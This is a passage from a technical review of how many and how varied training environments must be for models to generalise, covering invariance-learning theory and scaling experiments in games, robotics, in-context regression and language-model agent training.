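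Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the spread of the spurious features has a random component drawn independently for each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups. Each round uses a new group and keeps the largest set of remaining feature directions whose spread matches across that group. A spurious direction may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match in the next as well. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so removing fifty takes about six rounds. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, d_s, apart from smaller factors.

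The random component does not help every method. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, IRM can still fail with d_s or fewer environments, and that ERM can then do worse than chance on new environments. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle because it relies heavily on the exact model.

| Method | Environments needed | With 50 spurious dimensions | Main assumption about the environments |
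|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 1 | 51 | Their effects do not line up |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | 51 | Their effects do not line up |
| ISR-Mean for k classes | about d_s/k + 1 | 6, with ten classes | Averages for different classes shift in different directions |
| Iterative feature matching | grows with log d_s | depends on unstated constants | The spread of spurious features varies randomly |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | One noise level, shared by all spurious features, differs |

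The guarantees for the methods in the table hold only for linear mixtures and unlimited examples from each environment. A developer cannot choose a method solely on how few environments it needs, because each reduction in that number relies on an assumption about how the environments differ. That assumption may fail in practice, since two hospitals might differ in the noise of some spurious features but not others.

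The assumption of a linear mixture is just as important. For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, and on the training data it matches the best invariant predictor except on a tiny share of inputs that shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In an environment far from the training ones, it behaves like ERM, and if the spurious relation is strongly reversed there, it can be wrong on about 97.5 per cent of inputs.

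The training environments would have to roughly cover the space of possible environments to rule out this solution, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could then be expected to do just as well. They prove that the bad solution exists and that IRM's objective does not penalise it much. Their theorem does not cover whether ordinary training of a neural network would reach that solution.

### Measuring diversity by size and by direction

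The counts so far treat environments as either lined up or not. Zhou and colleagues measure how far apart they are, which makes it possible to ask how much data each environment must supply. They divide the d dimensions of the input into k invariant and d − k spurious ones. Their separation γ is, in the simplest case, the largest difference in any spurious feature's effect between any two environments:

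γ = max |μₑ,ⱼ − μₑ′,ⱼ|, over all pairs of environments e, e′ and all spurious features j.

At hospitals 1 and 2, γ is 1, because the mark's effect is 1 at one and 0 at the other. Yet the sum remains hidden. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and introduce a second measure, the environment-difference matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. The two hospitals differ by (1, −1), so

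F = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], with eigenvalues 0 and 2.

The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction (1, 1), which is the sum of mark and blur. Adding hospital 3 gives

F = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], with eigenvalues 1 and 3.

The smallest eigenvalue has risen from 0 to 1, while γ is still 1. A developer who looked only at γ would not notice that the third hospital had made any difference.

The smallest eigenvalue of F can also be misleading because F sums over all pairs. Listing each of the three hospitals twice would raise it from 1 to 4 without adding a new kind of hospital. Dividing F by the number of pairs prevents this increase, and the same duplication then lowers the eigenvalue slightly, from 0.33 to 0.27.

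Zhou and colleagues prove that if F has full rank, meaning its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, then the invariant features are identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences. That is, unlimited data from these environments would single them out. The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so full rank takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold as d_s + 1. If all the effects are identical in every environment, the environments have the same distribution and no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

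Between these extremes, the amount of data needed depends on γ. Zhou and colleagues give a critical number of examples per environment,

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and C is a constant that depends on matters such as noise. The product k(d − k) is the number of independent quantities needed to specify which k-dimensional part of the input is invariant. With fewer than half of n* examples per environment, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice n*, some method has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

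Suppose there are 10 invariant dimensions, 9 spurious ones and 10 environments. If γ is 1, n* is 9C. Halving γ to 0.5 raises n* to 36C, because random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times the data. If γ stays the same, doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total doesn't change.

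This formula applies only if the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed fraction of γ², so it does not apply to hospitals 1 and 2, where that eigenvalue is zero. Zhou and colleagues also state that they assume, rather than prove, that the problem is well behaved close to the correct solution. The constant C is unspecified, so the formula gives developers a scaling rule but not a number of X-rays.

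Diversity in the spurious features may not be enough either. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, splits "sufficiently diverse" into two conditions that can fail independently. In Patel's setting, the variables are known, and some are causes of the outcome while others are its effects. The first condition is that the environments must change how the effects arise, as when one hospital inserts chest drains more readily than another. Otherwise a model that uses the effects will look invariant.

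The second condition requires the environments to vary the causes as well. Suppose age affects the risk of a disease, and every training hospital has the same mix of ages among otherwise similar patients. A model that ignores age will look invariant across those hospitals, but its predictions will be inaccurate at a hospital with much older patients. A developer who varied only scanners and marks would miss this problem. Even when both conditions hold, more than one set of variables is invariant, because the relation stays the same if we add a variable that is not an effect of the outcome to the full set of causes. Patel proves that the direct causes are the smallest invariant set.

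### Do larger shifts help ordinary training?

All these results concern methods that compare environments. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that larger differences between training environments also help ERM, which pools the data. If they are right, developers could benefit from diverse environments without a special training method.

Their main theorem considers E environments, each with its own correct labelling rule. The difference between any two environments, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most α. For any learned rule, they bound the share of environments where it differs from the correct rule by at least ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, they state, this share is at most

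1 − σ + √(log(1/δ)/(2E)), where σ = (α + log 2)/log(E − 1).

A larger α makes this bound smaller, from which they conclude that a larger shift brings the learned rule closer to the correct ones.

The inequality bounds error in the wrong direction. The expression 1 − σ has the form of Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing which of several distributions produced some data. Fano's inequality gives the minimum probability of error for any method, so a larger α lowers that minimum but does not cap the error a particular method makes. Zhou and colleagues use Fano's inequality in the usual direction, to prove that every method fails when data are too scarce.

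The problem is clear when ε is zero, which the theorem allows. Every rule differs from every other by at least zero, so the true share is 100 per cent. Yet with 1,001 environments and the largest permitted α, σ equals 1 and the stated bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 4 per cent. The theorem also covers any learned rule, so it would have to hold even for one that gives every patient the wrong diagnosis. And α is only an upper limit on the shift, so a set of identical environments satisfies the theorem's condition for every positive α. The second theorem, for noisy labels, has the same form and the same problem.

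ERM does improve in Zheng and Teng's experiments, but two things change at once. The first experiment is a regression with one causal feature and one spurious feature, which equals the outcome plus noise. One dataset has three environments, with noise variances of 1, 2 and 3, and the other has thirty, with variances from 1 to 30. ERM comes closer to the correct model on the second dataset, which has both more environments and a wider range of noise variances.

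The average noise variance, however, rises from 2 to 15.5. In this model, ERM's weight on the spurious feature is 1/(1 + average variance), so it falls from 33 to 6 per cent. A single environment with a noise variance of 15.5 would give the same weight without any shift. ERM improves because the spurious feature has become a worse predictor in the pooled data.

The same confusion affects the second experiment, which uses coloured digits. Colour disagrees with the label at a fixed rate in each training environment, and 90 per cent of the time in the test environment.

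| Training environments (rate of disagreement) | Gap | Colour's accuracy in the pooled data | ERM's test accuracy | IRM's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 85% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 50% | 40 points | 70% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

Zheng and Teng also varied the gap in smaller steps. As it widened from 10 to 55 points, ERM's test accuracy rose from 28 to 56 per cent. But they kept the first environment at 10 per cent, so widening the gap also made colour a less accurate predictor overall.

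A different design would separate the two explanations. It would compare two training environments that both have disagreement rates of 15 per cent with another two that have rates of 5 and 25 per cent. If the environments are equally large, both pairs produce the same pooled data, and ERM would learn the same model from either. A larger gap therefore cannot help ERM unless it also changes the pooled data.

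A method that compares environments could benefit from the gap itself. IRM's gain from 15.2 to 57.4 per cent fits this explanation, although colour's lower accuracy probably accounts for some of the gain. IRM's results also vary widely between studies. With training environments at 10 and 20 per cent, Lin and colleagues measured 66.4 per cent, while Zheng and Teng measured 15.2 per cent. Two environments are enough in theory to identify colour as spurious in this task, but success in training also depends on how researchers implement and tune the method.

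### Identifiable does not mean easy to find

Even if the environments identify the invariant features, finding those features may take too long. The difficulty is clearest when the developer has a list of separate variables and wants to know which to use.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for this case: for every set of variables that would bring in spurious information, the best linear predictor based on that set must differ between at least two environments. The condition does not specify a number of environments, and two hospitals can be enough. If mark and blur are separate variables, the best predictor that uses both puts all its weight on the mark at hospital 1 and all its weight on the blur at hospital 2, and this difference exposes them. The sum of mark and blur could go undetected at these hospitals only because the earlier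 methods build their own features from the image and can choose any combination.

Fan and colleagues prove that their method uses data efficiently, but it may have to search every possible set of variables. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ sets, and each additional variable doubles the number.

A faster algorithm that always works probably does not exist. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero best linear predictor in two environments. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result holds even if the developer knows the exact relations among all the variables,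 so more data would not help. It also holds in cases where the invariant set is identifiable. By contrast, finding the best ordinary linear predictor takes only routine arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues prove a related result with as few as two environments, but it shows less about invariance. They start with a prediction problem that has a few useful variables among many useless ones, and they assume that this problem is hard. They then add one spurious feature whose correlation with the answer differs between environments, which makes it easy to detect. The remaining difficulty is finding the useful variables, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

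Both hardness results concern the worst case, and real problems may have structure that makes them easier. Gu and colleagues propose an efficient method that finds the invariant predictor when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, but a developer may not know whether they do. For learned features, Zhou and colleagues list conditions that would make the search tractable, such as spurious features whose correlations with the answer visibly change between environments.

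With limited data, even a test of a single candidate set can wrongly reject one that is truly invariant. Patel tried several statistical tests of invariance, each set to reject truly invariant sets no more than 5 per cent of the time. One natural design rejected them 49.3 per cent of the time, and another rejected them every time. The design Patel chose rejected them less often, but still more than 5 per cent of the time.

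## Experiments that vary the number of environments in games, robotics and regression

The theorems contain unspecified constants or assume linear models, so a developer can't use them to work out how many environments a real neural network needs. When environments are easy to generate, researchers can measure the number by training copies of the same model on different numbers of environments and testing each copy on environments it has not seen.

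### Game levels

CoinRun, an early and influential example, is a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A program builds each level from a random seed. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The team trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels played each one fewer times. The table shows the share of levels completed, averaged over five runs, for a three-layer network and a deeper one.

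| Training levels | Three-layer: training levels | Three-layer: new levels | Deeper: training levels | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's score on new levels came within two points of its training score, and with more levels it flattened near 98 per cent. The three-layer network needed 16,000 levels to come as close, and the gap narrowed partly because its score on the training levels had dropped by ten points. The number of levels needed to close the gap therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

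Adding levels can still raise scores after the gap between training and new levels has closed. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins, agents trained for two billion steps scored 12.2 on both training and new levels when they had 25,600 training levels, and 15.2 on both when they had 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute such gains to an implicit curriculum, in which a larger set of levels helps the agent learn skills that transfer between training levels. In a third game, a maze, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at 128,000.

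*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels.

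Agents trained on levels in one fixed order, as in many older video-game benchmarks, became competent at the first several levels. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Robots in real rooms

Programs can't generate real kitchens and offices, so robotics researchers have to go and collect data in them. In the experiments in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate a task about 110 times in each of up to 32 environments, and a robot then learned to imitate the demonstrations. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

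The researchers varied the rooms with the same object, then the objects in the same room, and finally both together, with a different object in each room. For this last case they tested every policy in eight new rooms with new objects. Testers graded each step of the task, and a score of 1 meant a perfect performance. These are the results for the mouse task:

| Room–object pairs | Score, about 450 demonstrations in total | Score, all demonstrations | Shortfall from 1, all demonstrations | Shortfall according to the power law |
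|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | – | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Spreading about 450 demonstrations over 32 pairs instead of 4 raised the score from 0.39 to 0.85. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations from the same 32 pairs raised it only to 0.92. In a further test with 16 rooms, 64 objects and between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations, scores stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations. By contrast, scores had not levelled off as the number of pairs rose to 32.

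The researchers describe the effect of rooms and objects as a power law:

shortfall = c × N⁻ᵃ,

where N is the number of rooms, objects or pairs. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations once the rooms and objects were fixed.

A fit to the six mouse-task scores gives c = 1.26 and a = 0.68. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the shortfall by 2⁻⁰·⁶⁸, or about 0.62, and halving the shortfall takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. With unrounded coefficients, reducing the shortfall to 0.01, for a score of 0.99, would take 1,191 pairs. The researchers published this prediction and left it for future work to check.

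The estimate of 1,191 pairs is unreliable. It may be too high, because the measured shortfall fell faster than the fitted line at the end of the range, and a fit without the two smallest counts gives about 300 pairs. It may also be too low. The researchers acknowledge that some error may remain however much data they collect, but six points were too few to estimate it. If that remaining error is above 0.01, no number of pairs will produce a score of 0.99. The researchers also trained only one policy for each combination of pairs and demonstrations, so the results do not show how much a different choice of rooms would have changed the score.

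Their practical advice relies less on the formula. They recommend 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each, and they tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. In the eight new rooms, the robot succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials at folding towels and 90 per cent at unplugging chargers.

Other robotics research offers only indirect evidence on the power law. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found that performance generally follows power laws in data, model size and computing power. But they measured data in units such as demonstrations and images, so their results cannot confirm a power law in the number of rooms. They report exponents of −0.446 to −0.844 for the room and object experiments, which means that halving the shortfall would take 2.3 to 4.7 times as many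 environments or objects.

In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a power law that does include a floor. The law depends on how much past experience a robot can reuse, not on the number of rooms, and they present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

### A threshold in regression

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used it to study how many tasks a model must train on before it can solve new ones. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, and each answer is the sum of an input's numbers weighted by those coefficients, plus noise. The model receives up to 16 inputs with their answers and predicts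 each answer from the current input and the earlier examples.

Every task is an environment with its own relation between inputs and answers. The invariant part is the procedure for working out the coefficients.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on pools of up to about a million tasks, with a fixed total of 128 million training sequences. They compared each model with two ideal solutions. One is a memoriser, which treats every task as if it came from the training pool. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal for new tasks in this setting. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression.

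The effect of further training changes at the reported threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same pool made the model more like the memoriser. Above it, the model instead became more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. The curve levels off there because the model is already close to the best possible performance on new tasks.

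The threshold changes with the set-up. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. Penalising large weights lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds that may explain some of this variation. The first arises because memorising takes longer with more tasks, while the general solution takes about the same time to form. The second probably arises because a network can store only a limited number of tasks. The number of tasks a model needs can therefore depend on how long it trains and how large it is. The basic shift from memorising to generalising still seems robust, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports it in other settings,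 including one with balls drawn from urns.

### The spread and shape of the tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a much lower threshold for a simplified transformer. In the limit of large inputs, long prompts and plentiful training data, the transition comes when the number of tasks equals the number of coefficients. With fewer tasks, the training tasks never vary in some directions, much as two hospitals could not expose the sum of mark and blur. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the same transition when the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others.

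The threshold is low partly because the simplified model cannot represent the full memorising solution. Turnbull and Simon (2026) make this point in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, then show that a model that can memorise may also need very few tasks, if the researcher picks them well. For tasks with three coefficients, they chose four whose average was zero and spread was equal in every direction. A network with fixed internal features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training examples.

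They then trained full transformers on 256 tasks with eight coefficients each, far fewer tasks than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The pools of tasks had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Models trained on ordinary random pools first approached ridge regression and later began to memorise. Models trained on a symmetric pool with the kurtosis of a bell curve generalised throughout training.

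In Turnbull and Simon's account, a model first learns the average and spread of the training tasks, which gives it something close to ridge regression. It later memorises the tasks by learning finer statistics that distinguish the training pool from the population. A larger random pool delays memorisation because its finer statistics are closer to the population's. The number of tasks is therefore a proxy for how well the pool resembles the population. But the researchers could build a small pool with the right statistics only because they knew the distribution of the test tasks, which a developer choosing training hospitals does not know.

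*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied the spread of the tasks instead. It treated each task as a point on a sphere and drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole. Every training sequence used a new task, so the number of tasks was not limited. When the cap extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the model did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With a wider cap, it did about equally well across the whole sphere.

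For tasks with ten coefficients, a 120-degree cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, so training already included most kinds of task. With three coefficients, the same cap covers only 75 per cent, yet the transition came at about the same angle.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models across 12 cap sizes and pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks. Models performed well on the whole sphere only when they had both enough tasks and a wide enough cap. Those with too few tasks failed even inside the cap, and those with many tasks from a narrow cap failed outside it.

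### Why the numbers differ

The robots succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials after training in 32 rooms, while game agents needed thousands of levels and transformers tens of thousands of tasks. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted as success. The deeper CoinRun network completed 80 per cent of new levels after training on 500. The figure of 1,191 pairs for the robots, if correct, is the number they would need for a near-perfect score. The regression threshold is the number of tasks at which further training stops encouraging memorisation, but the transformer was already beating the memoriser at a few hundred tasks.

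The models also started with different amounts of knowledge. The game agents and regression transformers learned from scratch, whereas the robots used an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures, which the count of 32 pairs doesn't include. When the robotics researchers replaced it with an untrained network of the same design and kept the same 32 pairs, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

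One environment can also contain more variety than another. A new room changes the lighting, the background and the clutter on the table. A new CoinRun level rearranges obstacles that the agent has often met before, and a new regression task changes eight numbers. A developer therefore cannot assume that the number of environments that was enough in one field will be enough in another, or even for a different network in the same game.

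### Test environments from the same generator

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately took the test environments from the same source as the training ones. If the test levels came from a different program, a low score could be due to the difference between the programs instead of a shortage of training levels. Raventós and colleagues could also calculate the best possible score on new tasks only because they knew the task distribution.

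These experiments test only whether an agent generalises to new levels from the same generator. Anything the generator puts in every training level also appears in every test level. CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, so even a million more levels from the same program would not reveal whether an agent had learned to seek the coin or only to avoid obstacles and head right.

The robot experiments have no generator in this strict sense, but the same team chose the training and test rooms. The hand-held gripper tracks its position from camera images, which can fail in dark places or in front of blank walls. The team checked that each place had enough visual detail, and suggests adding objects or textures where it does not. Success in the eight test rooms is therefore little evidence of how the robot would perform in a dim room with bare walls.

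Goddard and colleagues tested outside the training distribution, and *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also reports success on tasks that could not have appeared in training. In Goddard's main experiment, however, the test tasks were still weighted sums of the same kind of inputs, with only the coefficients changed. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the inputs themselves changed, or when the new coefficients were at right angles to all those in training.

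## Experiments that vary the number of environments for language-model agents

In the game experiments, each level counted as an environment, even though a single program generated all the levels of a game. Researchers who train language models as agents usually count the whole program as one environment, however many problems it can generate, and measure the effect of adding more programs. By this count, each Procgen game would be a single environment.

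### What a training environment contains

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) build each environment from a text template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that checks the answers. In their sorting environment, the template is an instruction to sort a list of numbers, the generator fills in a random list, and the checker compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. The model has to work out the answer without running code.

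Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the calculus environment, the generator makes up a function and differentiates it. The model then has to find a function with that derivative, while the checker only has to differentiate the model's answer.

Other environments imitate workplace software. In *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each one is a database with tools that read or change it. To book a flight, for example, an agent has to check the available seats, make the booking and update a calendar, and later actions depend on records that earlier ones changed. For some tasks a script checks the answer or the final state of the database, and for others a language model grades the result against a list of criteria.

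In reinforcement learning, these checks supply the reward. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Many projects first train the model to imitate recorded solutions.

### From one puzzle generator to 256

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematics and logic puzzles. They randomly chose 50 for testing and 256 of the rest for training. They also formed sets of 1, 4 and 16 from those 256, with each set contained in the next larger one. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

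Four language models were trained separately on each training set. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and ranged from one with no specialised training to two that had already been through reinforcement learning. The test had 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose as the training set grew.

Each training step used 128 problems, regardless of how many environments the model trained on. A model with one environment practised multiplication 128 times a step, while a model with 256 practised each environment about once every two steps. Training on more environments made up for the reduced practice in each.

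The multiplication generator can produce endless problems, but a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward, as happens when it always succeeds or always fails. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues capped the difficulty of a single environment at a low level, and the share of problems the model could learn from eventually fell to zero. In the main experiment, they avoided this by having the generator add a harder level, such as longer numbers to multiply, once a model got 90 per cent of the hardest current problems right.

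A lack of useful problems therefore doesn't explain why one environment did worse than four. A more likely explanation is that multiplication, however hard, gives no practice in searching a network or backing out of a dead end in a puzzle. It also doesn't discourage habits that work only for multiplication.

Adjusting the difficulty complicates the comparison, because a model trained on one environment can reach much harder levels than a model trained on 256. The test problems came from the five easiest levels, so the single-environment model may have done worse partly because it spent time on very long multiplications. Zeng and colleagues also tried only one sequence of nested sets. If they had started with Sudoku instead of multiplication, the gain from adding environments might have been larger or smaller.

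The test environments were new to the models, but some were similar to training environments. Judging by their names, the held-out Skyscraper puzzle and Countdown number game each have a close match among the 256 training environments, but not among the first 16. Part of the gain from 16 to 256 may come from such matches. The experiment is a good test of the population promise, because Zeng and colleagues drew the 256 training environments and the 50 test environments at random from the same collection. It is weaker evidence about environments that someone else designed for another purpose.

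In a further experiment that did use outside tests, Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving on its original set of about 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 hours of processor time, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 hours of continued training on the original problems. Training on the new environments therefore improved performance on outside tests, but the experiment did not vary the number of environments.

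### Should developers add environments or tasks?

Zeng and colleagues argue that developers should focus on adding environments, because a single environment can supply unlimited problems. This argument holds only if more problems of the same kind soon stop helping and new kinds of problem continue to help.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems. Its scores levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought little benefit.

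They then compared a model trained on one environment with a model trained on four, using 20,000 artificial problems in each case. The first model trained only on writing programs to match example inputs and outputs. The second trained on 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 from each of three other environments: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

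The model trained on four environments did better on mathematics, which neither model had trained on. It was slightly less likely to solve coding problems on the first attempt but more likely to solve them within ten attempts. The other model improved on easy coding problems but got worse at medium ones, a problem the four-environment model avoided.

The total number of problems was the same, so extra data cannot explain these results, but the choice of environments might. Working out what a program will do with a given input may be better preparation for mathematics than writing programs. Training separately on 20,000 problems from each of the other three environments would show whether the model benefited from variety or from one particularly useful environment. The four kinds of problem may also have differed in difficulty.

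Whether to add environments also depends on their cost. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) used language models to build simulated tool sets automatically, at an average cost of about $1.02 per environment and 6 cents per task. A new environment therefore costs as much as about 16 new tasks in an existing one, and it still needs tasks of its own before it can be used for training.

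Zeng and colleagues found it harder to build environments automatically. When they asked leading language models to write puzzle environments, they had trouble getting clear instructions, varied problems and reliable checkers without human help. They wrote all 400 environments themselves, so adding an environment took far more work than adding a problem.

### From ten tool sets to two thousand

Dong and colleagues built the largest collection, with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. They gathered topics from sources such as industry documents and public listings of real software tools. One agent collected data on each topic from the web, and another wrote and tested the tools. They trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments and tested them on parts of three tool-use benchmarks.

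The average score rose from 18.4 per cent with no environments to 38.5 per cent with all of them. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly. Web search accounts for about half of the gain, because its score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The other three scores, for database work, multi-step function calls and airline customer service, rose from an average of about 22 to 36 per cent.

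The starting score of 18.4 per cent is for the original model, Qwen3-8B, before any of this training. The first increase therefore includes everything the model gained from being trained to use tools at all. In the main version of the method, that training begins with 40,000 example solutions from a stronger model. A model trained for just as long on a single environment would be a better baseline for measuring the value of variety.

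The slower gains after 500 environments may be due to overlap between later environments and earlier ones, as Dong and colleagues suggest when they say that early expansion fills the most important gaps. Or the model may have had too little practice in each environment. The main training run used 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, which is only two or three per environment if they were spread evenly over the full collection.

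Smaller collections have produced comparable gains. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used 85 environments and compared their models with published models from two projects that used more. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks:

| Training | Environments | Tasks | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
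| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The project with the most environments did worst, and its larger model scored slightly below the original, so a large number of environments does not guarantee a good result. But the projects also differed in how they built their environments, wrote their tasks and trained their models, so the table does not show that 85 environments are better than 526, or that EnvFactory would gain nothing from more. EnvFactory's larger model also beat EnvScaler's by less than one point.

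Both projects also varied the number of environments within their own collections. Song and colleagues found the steepest improvement between 0 and 20 environments and slower improvement after that. Their curve, like Dong's, starts from a model without this training.

Xu and colleagues compared random sets of 50 and 75 environments with the full set of 85. They conclude that returns were diminishing, because the gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a constant gain per environment would produce the same pattern.

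The experiments differ in whether they separate the number of environments from the amount of training data:

| Experiment | Environments compared | Amount of training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16 and 256 | Same number of problems per step | 50 other environments from the same collection |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 1 and 4 | 20,000 problems in both cases | Coding and mathematics benchmarks |
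| Dong and colleagues | 0 to 1,978 | Not given with the results | Parts of three tool-use benchmarks |
| Song and colleagues | Subsets of 140 | Appears to grow with the number of environments | Two tool-use benchmarks |
| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75 and 85 | Appears to grow with the number of environments | One tool-use benchmark |

Only Zeng's and Sancaktar's experiments clearly rule out extra data as the explanation for any gains, and the larger of them stops at 256 environments. Nobody has shown with the same control that going from hundreds to thousands of environments helps because of the added variety. Even with equal numbers of problems, the amount of computation can differ, since a model may write much longer answers in some environments than in others.

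The tool-use benchmarks come from other research groups, which makes them a more independent test than Zeng's held-out puzzles. But in both the benchmarks and the training environments, the agent has to read descriptions of tools, call the tools with the right arguments and respond to the results. A high score is evidence that the agent can handle new software in this format, but weaker evidence about work that doesn't come with a list of tools.

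### When training in one environment lowers performance in others

Adding environments looks more valuable if training in a single one does harm. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in the others. They used an online shop (WebShop), a puzzle about pushing boxes (Sokoban), simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld). The table gives success rates for one of their two starting models, with scores in the training environment in bold:

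| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

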